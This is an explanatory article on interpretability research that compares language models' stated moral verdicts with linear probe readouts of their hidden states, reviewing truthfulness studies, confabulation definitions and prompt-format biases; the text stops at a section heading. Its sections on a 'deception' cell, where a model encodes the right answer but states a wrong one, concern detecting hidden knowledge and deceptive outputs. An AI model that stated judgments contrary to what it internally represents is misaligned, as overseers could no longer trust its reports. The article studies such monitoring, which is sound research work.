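# When a language model's moral verdict and its internal readout disagree

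## What a probe, a stated verdict and a human label are

Researchers can study how a language model judges a moral question by reading its answer, which may be "acceptable" or "unacceptable", or a paragraph that favours one side. They can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing that answer. A small classifier, called a probe, can often use those numbers to predict how people judged the same case. Sometimes the answer and the probe disagree.

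In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models a case in which an amateur marathon runner sees a shortcut that would save several minutes, with little chance of anyone noticing. At least seven models strongly preferred the shortcut, with a probability of 75% or more, although human annotators had marked staying on the route as clearly better. The study ran no probes, but suppose one of these models answers "acceptable" while a probe on its internal numbers puts the probability of "unacceptable" at 0.9.

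Several things could explain that. The model may compute something close to the ordinary human judgment but lose it in the last steps before the answer. The answer may depend on the wording of the question, so that swapping the order of the options would reverse it. The probe may respond mostly to a stock phrase of cheating stories, such as "unlikely that anyone would notice". Or the model may be nearly undecided, with "acceptable" only slightly ahead. For factual questions, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted such disagreements partly by how confident the probe and the answer each were. Doing the same for moral questions requires care about what the probe and the answer each measure.

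### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state, which in a mid-sized model is a list of a few thousand numbers. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes how attention heads in a layer bring in information from earlier tokens and the neurons of a feed-forward block change the vector further. Information flows only forwards through the text, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. A final linear step also turns that token's vector from the last layer into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these probabilities to choose the next token. For these reasons moral probing usually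 starts at the last token, as it does in that paper and in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

A linear probe turns one hidden state h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The term w·h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the total z to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, 2.2 gives about 0.9, and −2.2 gives about 0.1. The weights w define a single direction in the space of hidden states, and p depends only on how far h lies along it.

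To train a probe, a researcher runs the model over many moral cases that people have labelled, stores the hidden state at one chosen layer for each case, and fits w and b by logistic regression so that the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model does not change. The researcher then scores the probe on cases not used in the fitting. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) did this at every layer, with separate probes for five kinds of moral question. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe for questions about virtue reached 95% accuracy and the one for utilitarian questions reached 84%.

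A probe's output estimates the kind of label the probe was fitted to, which can be what human annotators said or, if it was fitted to the model's own answers, what the model will answer next.

The advantage of such a plain classifier is that it has little room to learn the task on its own. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes a check for this. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the probe again. Any accuracy it then reaches must come from memorising, so only the gap between the real and random results (the probe's "selectivity") can reflect the model. Linear probes tend to do well on this check and more complex ones badly. Belinkov adds that the check was built for properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences, the form moral cases take.

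Near-duplicates should also stay together when data is divided for training and testing. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of cause-and-effect questions, did this with each prompt and its reversed version. Moral datasets need the same precaution because many of them pair a wrong act with an innocent one that differs by a few words.

### Reading the verdict

The quickest way to get a verdict is to look at the probabilities of answer words without having the model write anything. Liga and colleagues gave models phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", added up the probabilities of 14 positive next words (acceptable, justified, right and so on) and subtracted those of 14 negative ones. In their work on factual statements, Liu and colleagues used only two answers on some datasets, "true" and "false", and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. If a model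 assigns 0.30 to "acceptable", 0.10 to "unacceptable" and 0.60 to other words, rescaling the first two gives 0.75 for "acceptable".

The rescaling hides how much probability the model gave to any verdict at all, which can be very little. Liga and colleagues found that a model with one billion parameters put only 2 to 16% of its probability on evaluative words when the prompt ended in a bare "is". Placing two example judgments before the prompt raised this to 31 to 63%.

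The slower way is to let the model write a response and then determine which action it favors. Scherrer and colleagues sampled several responses per question and used matching rules to assign each one to an action. They asked every question in six forms (three templates, each with the options in both orders) and averaged over the forms. They dropped refusals where they could, but when a model gave no usable answer to a question form, they recorded a probability of 0.5. The results therefore don't distinguish these cases from an even split between the two actions.

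The fast and slow methods can give different verdicts for the same model. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared them on multiple-choice questions and concluded that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) write, especially when a sensitive topic makes refusal likely. The models it tested are now old, but the problem applies directly to moral questions. A probe's result might differ from the first-token verdict but match the verdict in the text that follows.

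Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, avoided one source of mismatch by taking the probe reading and the model's own rating at the same token of the same run. The model, Gemma 4 12B, rated the motives of a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. They put both measures on one scale, where 1 is the level of texts that state the motive outright. For intent to harm the colleague, the two did not differ reliably. For duty, when the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, the rating was 1.18 and the probe reading was 0.69. The study covers motives rather than verdicts on acts, but it shows that a model's report and its internal readout can differ on moral material even when both are taken at the same token.

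### Confidence, entropy and calibration

A probability p near 0.5 barely favours either side, so any comparison needs a measure of how strongly each reading favours one. Xu and colleagues define confidence as 2|p − 0.5|, so a probe score of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.8 and a score of 0.55 has a confidence of 0.1. The same formula works for a rescaled verdict.

Entropy measures the opposite, how spread out the probability is over the options. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

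H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and its unit is the bit. An even split gives 1 bit, an 80/20 split about 0.72 bits and a 99/1 split about 0.08. With only two options, entropy and confidence carry the same information, and entropy becomes the more useful of the two when there are three or more answers or when a researcher pools many samples.

Pooling answers across question forms can hide how consistent a model is within each form. If a model always chooses the shortcut in three forms and always rejects it in the other three, its pooled answers split evenly, giving an entropy of 1 bit, even though its answer never changes within a form. Scherrer and colleagues therefore report the average entropy within a question form separately from the consistency between forms. High entropy within forms suggests that the question itself is ambiguous to the model, while low consistency between forms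 suggests that the answer depends on the wording.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a probe or model gives match how often it is right, which neither confidence nor entropy measures. When a well-calibrated probe or model gives a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. Suppose a probe gives its preferred side a probability of 0.9 on 100 cases and matches the human label on 70 of them, and gives 0.6 on another 100 and matches on 60. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the first group and exactly calibrated on the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of cases, which here is 0.10.

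Moral probes can fail badly on kinds of cases they were not fitted to. When Xu and colleagues tested a probe fitted to commonsense cases on questions of justice, it scored 51%, no better than guessing. The probes stayed confident across such transfers, with calibration error rising above 0.4. A confident probe score is therefore informative only on cases that resemble the training cases.

For moral questions, "correct" can only mean "matches what people said". If 60% of people call an act wrong, the majority label is "wrong", and a probe output of 0.6 looks underconfident against that label. But 0.6 is correct if the target is the share of people who call the act wrong. The appropriate target depends on the cases.

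### Two sources of human labels

The larger source is ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has five parts: justice, virtue, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Justice examples are labeled by whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable, virtue examples by whether a character trait fits a scene, and utilitarian examples by which of two situations is more pleasant. Only the commonsense examples are labeled directly by whether an act is wrong, so they are the natural choice for comparing probes with verdicts.

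ETHICS deliberately leaves out dilemmas. Hendrycks and colleagues had other workers relabel the examples and threw out those with low agreement. The commonsense part has about 10,000 short scenarios by paid writers and 11,000 longer ones from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Each forum post needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement to be included. The writers and annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels.

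The commonsense label separates clearly wrong acts from all others, so a probe trained on it has not learned to separate good from bad. Its "acceptable" class includes everything from kindness to mild rudeness.

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 cases on which the forum's users were split. The uncertainty of models at the time was a poor way to tell these cases from the clear ones. The best model scored 69% on a measure where chance is 50%.

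The second source is MoralChoice, the survey by Scherrer and colleagues that contains the marathon runner. In each of its 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action breaks a common moral rule such as "do not cheat" and the other is plainly better. GPT-4 drafted these scenarios, and three annotators checked each one, with the majority deciding. Each of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios offers two unattractive actions, such as helping a terminally ill mother to die or refusing her. The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand and used an older OpenAI model to generate more from them.

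The questions in the high-ambiguity half were designed to have no clear answer, and none has a preferred action, so neither a probe nor a verdict can be right or wrong on them. They can still show whether a model favors one action. Most of the 28 models gave uncertain answers, but GPT-4 and a handful of others averaged about 0.7 bits of entropy, roughly an 80/20 split.

### Information that is present and information that is used

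A probe that predicts human labels well shows that the hidden state contains information about those labels, but not that the model uses this information to produce its answer. Belinkov attributes this gap to the procedure, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its accuracy is measured without reference to the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used synthetic data to show that models can encode information they don't need. Their probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise that could not help the model with its task.

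To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to add something to the hidden state or remove something from it and see whether the answer changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this for a probe of factual truth. They broke the hidden state into thousands of learned components and compared those the probe weighted most with those the model's True/False answer was most sensitive to. Only about 12% overlapped. Removing components on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing those only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

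The best moral evidence on this point comes from Liga and colleagues, and it supports the same conclusion. They asked 14 models whether a phrase was a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The models gave the same answer as human annotators 81 to 92% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The models clearly have this information, but removing the direction that carries it from the eight smaller models reduced the preference for the morally better option by only 2 to 11% in seven of them.

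Probe accuracy also did not distinguish the attention heads that matter for the verdict from random ones. The probe, a linear classifier, could identify the standard with 83% accuracy from the output of ten heads that matter, and with the same accuracy from ten heads chosen at random. But on ETHICS scenarios, removing the ten heads that matter eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable cases, while removing random heads eliminated 1 to 3%.

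Some moral directions affect a model's output. Yu and colleagues found that adding directions for moral concerns such as care or fairness to the hidden states, a technique called steering, shifted their models' moral answers in predictable ways. But when Xu and colleagues steered along the directions their ETHICS probes had found, the models changed their preference between options A and B without improving in ethical accuracy. The probes' predictions also changed a lot under rewording, which suggests that they had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing. Researchers therefore have to test, for each probe, whether the model uses what the probe reads. Liu and colleagues note that a model may also rely on a feature that a probe does not find, so a failed probe is not conclusive.

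## How truthfulness research sorts disagreements between probes and answers

By 2023, probes for factual truth had often been more accurate than the language models' own answers. Some researchers concluded that the models were lying, meaning that they encoded the truth but stated something else. Liu and colleagues tested that conclusion by sorting the disagreements according to how confident the probe and the model were and which of them was right.

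The researchers tested GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), which were weak models even by the standards of 2023. The questions came from three datasets: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a short passage; SciQ, which has science exam questions; and CREAK, which has claims about people, places and things that take some common sense to check. For each item, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model's output and the probe assigned to the correct answer. The probes were generally more accurate.

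Stephen Casper, one of Liu's coauthors, illustrated the pattern in a December 2023 talk with a model whose answers are 70% accurate and a probe that is 75% accurate. The five-point gap is a net difference, so it doesn't show that the model answers wrongly on about 5% of the questions while it represents the right answer internally. The same gap could arise if only the probe were right on 15% of the questions and only the answer were right on 10%, in which case the two would disagree on a quarter of the questions. The gap also doesn't measure how confident the model or the probe was when they disagreed.

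### Nine combinations of confidence and correctness

The scheme classes the probe and the model's output each as confidently wrong, uncertain or confidently right, depending on whether it gives the correct answer a low, middling or high probability. Combining the two classifications gives nine cells. The italicized names are Liu and colleagues' terms for kinds of disagreement, and the other labels are plain descriptions.

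| | Answer confidently wrong | Answer uncertain | Answer confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | *"deception"* | *heterogeneity* | both right |
| **Probe uncertain** | *model confabulation* | both uncertain | answer right, probe undecided |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | both wrong | *probe confabulation* | confident contradiction, probe wrong |

In model confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer although the probe finds no clear signal. In probe confabulation, the probe is confidently wrong while the model's answer is undecided. On a plot of the probe's output against the model's, the two agree along the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

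Liu and colleagues found no cluster of cases in the top left cell, where one would be expected if models often hid what they encoded. In most disagreements, the probe, the answer or both were uncertain, and the cases were spread fairly evenly on either side of the diagonal. Casper concluded that a model's answer and a probe are simply two ways of getting a prediction from the same model, through different processes.

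Casper also said that "deception" probably belongs in quotation marks. To deceive, the model would at least have to use the information the probe reads and then state the opposite, but the cell records only two probabilities and the correct answer.

Some cases outside the diagonal are not disagreements in the ordinary sense. If the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.55, both favor that answer, but the case still falls in the top middle cell because the model is uncertain. Researchers who want the cases where the probe and the model favor different answers have to select them separately.

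### Why the probes were more accurate

Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain questions, rather than to a larger share of answers that were both confident and correct. They had fitted the probes to many labeled examples, which brings a probe's probabilities closer to the actual frequencies, while the models had answered without any examples.

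Better calibration can raise accuracy even when neither the probe nor the model's answer carries much information about which statements are true. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.55 on 100 borderline statements, of which only 40 are true. It answers "true" every time and gets 40 right. A calibrated probe gives "true" a probability of 0.4 on the same statements, so it labels them all "false" and gets 60 right. The probe gets 20 more right because it has learned how often such statements are true, though it may be unable to distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

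If this explanation is correct, labeled examples should help the model's answers too. Liu and colleagues checked this by training the model itself on examples from each dataset, and its answers then beat the probe on two of the three. They also report similar results from unpublished experiments with a training objective that rewards consistency instead of using truth labels.

This control weakens the argument that a more accurate probe must have found hidden knowledge. It can't rule out hidden knowledge in particular cases, because fine-tuning may teach the model things it did not previously encode. It also doesn't explain why the probe remained more accurate on the third dataset.

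Moral comparisons usually have the same imbalance. A probe fitted to thousands of ETHICS examples can learn where the dataset's annotators drew the line between a wrong act and a merely rude one. A model prompted without examples isn't shown that line, so some of the probe's advantage may come from fitting the labeling convention.

### Two problems with "heterogeneity"

Liu and colleagues define heterogeneity as the probe doing better on some groups of questions and the model's answers doing better on others. For example, a probe might be right on 90% of science questions and 60% of sports questions, while the model's answers have the reverse pattern. With equal numbers of science and sports questions, both score 75% overall, so the totals don't show the difference.

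A single question can't show heterogeneity in the defined sense. To find it, a researcher has to choose groups of questions first, then compare the accuracy of the probe and the answers within each group. In their figure, however, Liu and colleagues also use "heterogeneity" to label the cell where the probe is confidently right and the answer is uncertain. A sports question with a probe score of 0.9 and an answer at 0.5 would land in that cell even though the probe is less accurate than the answers on sports. Differences in strength between the probe and the answers would also produce cases in other cells, including the one labeled "deception".

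The study's evidence that the two sides have complementary strengths comes from combining them in a weighted average, or ensemble:

p = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(answer)

The probe's score gets a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the answer's probability gets the rest. With λ = 0.5, a probe score of 0.9 and an answer probability of 0.3 combine to 0.6, so the ensemble gives the same verdict as the probe. With λ = 0.25, they combine to 0.45, and the ensemble gives the same verdict as the answer. The ensemble was more accurate than either the probe or the answer alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. This could be because each is better on different questions, but averaging two noisy readings can also raise accuracy without such a difference.

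A more recent study, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), uses "heterogeneous" to describe differences within the probe's own signal. The researchers trained probes on 12 models to predict whether a generated answer was wrong, then blocked information from flowing from the question's key words to later tokens. On some items the probe's prediction flipped, which shows that it depended on the link between question and answer. On others the prediction barely changed, and it stayed stable even when the researchers deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone.

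Luo and colleagues sorted the items by whether the prediction flipped, so two groups were bound to appear. The division is more convincing because a separate measure of how much the probe relied on the question had two distinct peaks, and because blocking randomly chosen words of the question changed little. The predictions that depended on the question tended to concern well-known subjects, while the others more often concerned obscure ones. A probe that relies on different information for familiar and obscure subjects may also differ in accuracy between them, which could be one source of heterogeneity as Liu and colleagues use the term.

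The vocabulary also lacks a term for the top middle cell. On a moral question, the probe may be confident while the model splits its probability almost evenly, writes that the answer depends on the circumstances, or declines to judge. These are hedged verdicts, a term Liu and colleagues do not use. Their scheme treats an uncertain answer as a middling probability and has no natural place for a refusal.

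### Sorting errors by asking again

One reading of an answer cannot show whether the model would give the same answer on another try. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, therefore sampled 30 responses to each question from four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They distinguished five patterns:

- The model refuses to answer in at least half of the responses.
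- It is right in at least half.
- It gives the same wrong answer in at least half. In some of these cases the right answer never appears, and in others it appears at least once.
- A right and a wrong answer compete, each appearing at least five times and at similar rates.
- The model gives more than ten different answers.

The patterns can overlap. Together they covered 96% of the errors that Mistral-7b-instruct, one of the models, made on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, this model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once.

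In their 2023 scheme, Liu and colleagues probed for whether a statement is true, while Orgad and colleagues probed for whether the model's own response is correct. The moral counterpart of the latter probe would be fitted to predict whether a verdict will match the human label, rather than to predict the label itself.

How well the probes worked depended heavily on where the researchers read the hidden state. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing scores 0.5. For Mistral-7b-instruct on the trivia questions, AUC was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the words that carry the answer, such as "Blaenavon". Some disagreements between a probe and an answer may therefore disappear when the probe reads a different token.

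Orgad and colleagues then let the probe choose among the 30 responses. The following figures are the percentages of trivia questions that Mistral-7b-instruct got right under three ways of picking a response. The model produces its default response by choosing the most probable token at every step.

| Pattern of responses | Default response | Most frequent response | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
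| All questions | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly right, with some errors | 88 | 99 | 89 |
| Right and wrong answers compete | 32 | 50 | 78 |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right one appears | 11 | 0 | 53 |

The last row includes the Blaenavon question, where only one of 30 responses was right and the probe picked it. This looks like strong evidence that the model encodes answers it rarely gives. Orgad and colleagues conclude that there is a significant disconnect between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

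But the row exaggerates the gap, because the researchers used the correct answers to define the row. Choosing the most frequent response fails there by definition, so almost any other method would look better. On questions the model mostly gets right, the probe did worse than choosing the most frequent response. Its overall gain over the default was eight points, and for the version of the model without instruction training there was no gain (62% against 63%). The probe was also trained on labeled examples, as in the 2023 study.

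A separate set of probes classified these patterns from the hidden state of the default response. For Mistral-7b-instruct, they identified refusals and scattered answers well, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84. Consistent errors, in which the model repeats a wrong answer, were the hardest to detect from the hidden state, with an AUC of only 0.67, and also the hardest to detect from the model's answers.

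Error detectors trained on one task also transferred poorly to others. On tasks that need different skills, they rarely outperformed a method that uses only output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several representations of truth, each tied to a kind of task. If so, there is little reason to expect a probe for factual truth to work on moral verdicts, and separate moral probes may conflict with one another.

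On contested moral questions, where no answer counts as correct, a researcher can still record whether a model's verdicts are stable, split or withheld, but cannot sort the stable ones into "consistently right" and "consistently wrong".

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

The cases closest to "deception" are those where a model has the right answer available but confidently gives a wrong one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases without using a probe to establish what the model had available. They kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly when asked plainly, then put the same questions in a different setting and looked for wrong answers given with high certainty.

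One setting was a message from a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test that they only needed to pass. The researchers counted an answer as certain if its certainty was above the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty.

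These errors recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. For a Llama model on trivia questions, 27% of the high-certainty errors found in either setting occurred in both, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning seemed to make models more certain of their wrong answers. In the child setting, roughly a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

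Simhi and colleagues show that high confidence in a wrong answer does not mean that the model lacks the right one, but they do not show why the model gave the wrong answer. In the test setting, most students get at most three of four questions right, so a wrong answer from Bob may partly be a fitting continuation of the story. The child setting has no such cue, so its result is harder to explain this way.

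The procedure can help check any apparent contradiction between a probe and a verdict on a moral question. If the model's verdict matches the probe's readout when someone asks the question plainly, the wording of the original prompt is a more likely explanation for the contradiction than a hidden moral judgment.

### What "confabulation" means in different studies

In the 2023 scheme, an answer is a confabulation if it is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain. Several later studies define the word differently, and some of their definitions exclude cases that are typical under others.

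Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The term excludes errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a misconception.

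Farquhar and colleagues detect arbitrary answers by sampling ten responses, grouping those that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall in one group, so a change of wording does not count as uncertainty. Over 30 combinations of task and model, this measure predicted errors with an AUC of 0.790. A classifier that read the model's final hidden state reached 0.687, even though it, unlike the entropy measure, was trained on labeled examples. The models in that comparison, such as Llama 2, are now old, but the result shows that reading hidden states is not automatically better than examining the outputs carefully.

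The 2023 definition from Liu and colleagues, which requires confidence, hardly overlaps with the 2024 definition from Farquhar and colleagues, which requires arbitrariness, when the answer is a single word. If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.95, about 95 of 100 samples from the same prompt will be "acceptable". A confident one-word verdict is therefore too stable to be arbitrary. Only longer answers can meet both definitions, because a model may pick one of several openings almost at random and then continue with confidence.

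*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by two separate properties, whether they stay the same across samples and whether their tokens have high probability. An "entrenched" error is stable and has high probability, while a "drifting" one has high probability but changes from sample to sample. A "knotted" error is stable but has low probability, and a confabulation has low probability and keeps changing.

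This scheme is meant to predict which errors each method will miss. Checking whether samples agree misses stable errors, and checking token probabilities misses confident ones. Both checks miss entrenched errors, which only a judge model with different training might catch. When the model must choose between two words, stability and probability measure nearly the same thing, so the scheme is mostly useful for longer answers.

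*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) nearly reverses the 2024 definition, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. It calls an error a confabulation only if the model, when asked the question in many equivalent ways, never gives the right answer and never expresses uncertainty. If some version of the question brings out the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error would be a semantic illusion, since the model sometimes answers correctly.

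These labels depend heavily on the instructions. With prompts that asked only for an answer, Kim and colleagues classed 36% of the errors as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When they added a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A model's moral verdict may likewise look confident or hedged depending on whether the prompt allows it to abstain.

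*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses "confabulation" in its broadest sense, to mean any confident wrong answer that a model gives when it could have refused.

| Source | An error is a confabulation if ... | Does it count if other samples are right? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | the answer is confident and the probe is uncertain | Yes; only one reading matters |
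| Farquhar and colleagues | the answer changes with irrelevant details | Yes; this is the typical case |
| Chauhan | the answer changes and has low probability | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | no version of the question yields the right answer or any expression of uncertainty | No |
| Kazei | the model answers instead of refusing | Yes |

Only the 2023 definition refers to a probe, so it is the one that can be used to compare a probe with a verdict. It needs a change for moral questions, because it requires the answer to be wrong. With that requirement removed, a confabulated verdict is a confident verdict on a case where the probe is uncertain, whether or not people agree with the verdict.

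All such categories also depend on where the researcher draws the line between confident and uncertain. Chauhan tested this for the four DECK categories. Setting the thresholds on one part of the data and applying them to the rest changed the share of cases in a category by up to 12 percentage points. Splitting each scale at its median changed one category's share by 34 points. A nine-cell table of moral cases would need the same test before anyone draws strong conclusions from the size of a cell.

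### When the probe misses the error too

The grid is most informative when the probe is right about something the model gets wrong. Chauhan used 500 unanswerable questions to examine a kind of error where the probe may not be right. The three models tested confidently fabricated answers to between 88% and 93% of them. Methods based on the models' outputs performed about as well as guessing, and some did worse.

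Chauhan then trained a probe on the last layer of one of the models, Llama-3-8B, to predict whether the model's answers to trivia questions were correct. The probe's AUC was 0.72 on other trivia questions but fell to 0.44 on the unanswerable questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A repetition at full numerical precision gave 0.43.

A probe on an earlier layer (8 of 32) did somewhat better, reaching 0.63. Of the four layers tested, only this one was still distinguishable from chance after a correction for multiple tests. The lower bound on its score was 0.51, so the signal is weak.

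The last layer may still contain the information. The probe was trained on answerable questions and tested on unanswerable ones, and probes often fail after such a change. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions also performed at chance, but it had only 18 correct responses to learn from.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer a reason why probes should miss some errors. They distinguish errors with no basis in what the model has learned from errors that come from a strong but misleading association. In the second case, they argue, the model recalls the association in the same way it recalls a fact. Hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, so the states for these errors largely overlap with those for correct answers.

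Such errors would often fall in the "both wrong" cell of the grid, where the probe and the answer agree, so a study of disagreements alone would leave them out. The moral equivalent might be a common prejudice that the model has absorbed from its training text and that affects both its verdict and the probe score. This is an inference from the factual results, and it is less certain for a probe fitted directly to human moral labels, which could correct for the prejudice if the labels do.

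Conversely, a probe can succeed without learning anything about the model's own state. Kazei tested this by comparing probes with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, subject and expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, a probe of the small model Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether the answer would be correct only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, a margin within the noise. The probe had a larger advantage over the question alone, 7.4 points, in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer on questions it didn't answer correctly.

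The same comparison would show whether a moral probe depends on stock phrases. If a classifier that sees only the text does as well as the probe, a disagreement between the probe and the verdict is no evidence of a conflict inside the model. Researchers have to repeat the check for each model they study because the results can differ greatly. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correctness probe beat the text-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions.

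## Getting a verdict and a probe score that can be compared

The disagreement subset is the set of cases on which the probe and the stated verdict favor different sides. A case can enter or leave this subset without any change in the model if the researcher asks the question differently, trains the probe on different labels, or moves the line between confident and uncertain.

### Forced choice, free text and advice

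A forced-choice prompt offers two answers and asks for one. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, used a mild version, "If you had to come down on one side, which would it be?", and let the model explain its answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses a stricter prompt that allows only the letters A and B and rules out answers that begin with "I cannot".

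The strict version gives a probability for each option, which a researcher can compare with a probe score. It also removes most hedged verdicts, because a model that would otherwise have declined to judge has to pick a letter, and may give that letter a probability of 0.9.

Free-text responses keep a model's hedges, but someone has to turn each response into a verdict. Huang (2026) found this easy in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Ten recent models read established moral dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and wrote what they would do. Two judge models from different families then recorded which course each response chose, or that it made no clear commitment. About 97.5% of the 23,035 responses committed to a course. The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored and never assigned opposite courses to the same response.

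Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had more trouble getting clear verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, where they gave four older models posts from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, with no instructions. On unaltered posts, 21% of the responses reached no verdict, compared with 2% or less under two prompts that asked for one. Two people sorted 100 of the uninstructed responses, a sample weighted toward ambiguous ones, into five categories of blame and agreed on 66%. They agreed on 89% when the only question was whether the response blamed the narrator.

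The task probably explains much of the difference, since Huang asked for a decision between two named courses of action and van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't ask for one. Free text is therefore a reasonable way to get a verdict if the prompt asks for one and the coding scheme has few categories, including "no clear commitment".

Advice is closer to what users ask for, but it is harder to compare with a probe. People who want advice often mention which way they lean, and the model's reply may shift toward that side. Pradhan and colleagues ask for advice twice, with the user leaning a different way each time, and average the scores of the two replies. Their scale runs from −4 to +4, and positive scores favor the side the model picks under forced choice. For example, replies of +3 and −1 average to +1. Half the difference between them, 2, measures how far each reply shifts toward the user's side.

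### Balancing answer words and option order

A model may answer "yes" because it approves, or because it is biased toward the word "yes" or toward that position in the list of options. If a researcher only asks "Do you approve?" and always lists "yes" first, the researcher can't tell approval from either bias.

Huang separates them by also asking the opposite question. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favors the act when "yes" expresses this ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). Then

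z = p₊ + p₋ − 1  and  b = p₊ − p₋

where z is the model's stance, from −1 to 1, and b is the pull of the answer format. If p₊ is 0.8 and p₋ is 0.4, the stance is 0.2 and the pull is 0.4. The plain average of the two probabilities, 0.6, carries the same information as z and is on the same scale as a probe score. Asking only the first question would have given 0.8.

The next step is to repeat both questions with "no" printed first. Suppose b is 0.4 with "yes" first and 0.2 with "no" first. Half the difference, 0.1, is a pull toward the option printed first, and half the sum, 0.3, is a pull toward "yes".

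That 0.3 could still come from a preference for the word "yes" or from a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes, since answering "yes" always affirms the proposal. To separate the two, Huang replaces the words with the letters A and B and varies the question, the meaning of the letters and their printed order, which makes eight combinations. In this test, some models with almost no yes-no bias strongly favored the affirmative answer. Averaging over the "approve" and "oppose" questions should still largely cancel this tendency if the model treats the two words as opposites.

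Averaging the two questions can again hide inconsistency, because a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.5, just like an undecided one. Researchers should therefore report b alongside the average and set aside cases where b is large, which have no readable verdict.

The probe needs the same balancing. If A is the acceptable option in every training prompt, the probe can learn to detect the letter instead of acceptability. If the verdict is an average over eight forms while the probe score comes from one, a disagreement may only reflect that form.

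Huang also had the models rate the acceptability of each course of action on numerical scales. Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with these ratings and 0.87 with the balanced yes-no stance. When three such different methods agree, the verdict is unlikely to be a product of the question format.

This requires good records of how each question was asked. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of moral judgments in several languages, records the question form, allowed answers, option order, repeat number, exact prompt and meaning of each answer letter for each item.

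### Four things a probe can predict

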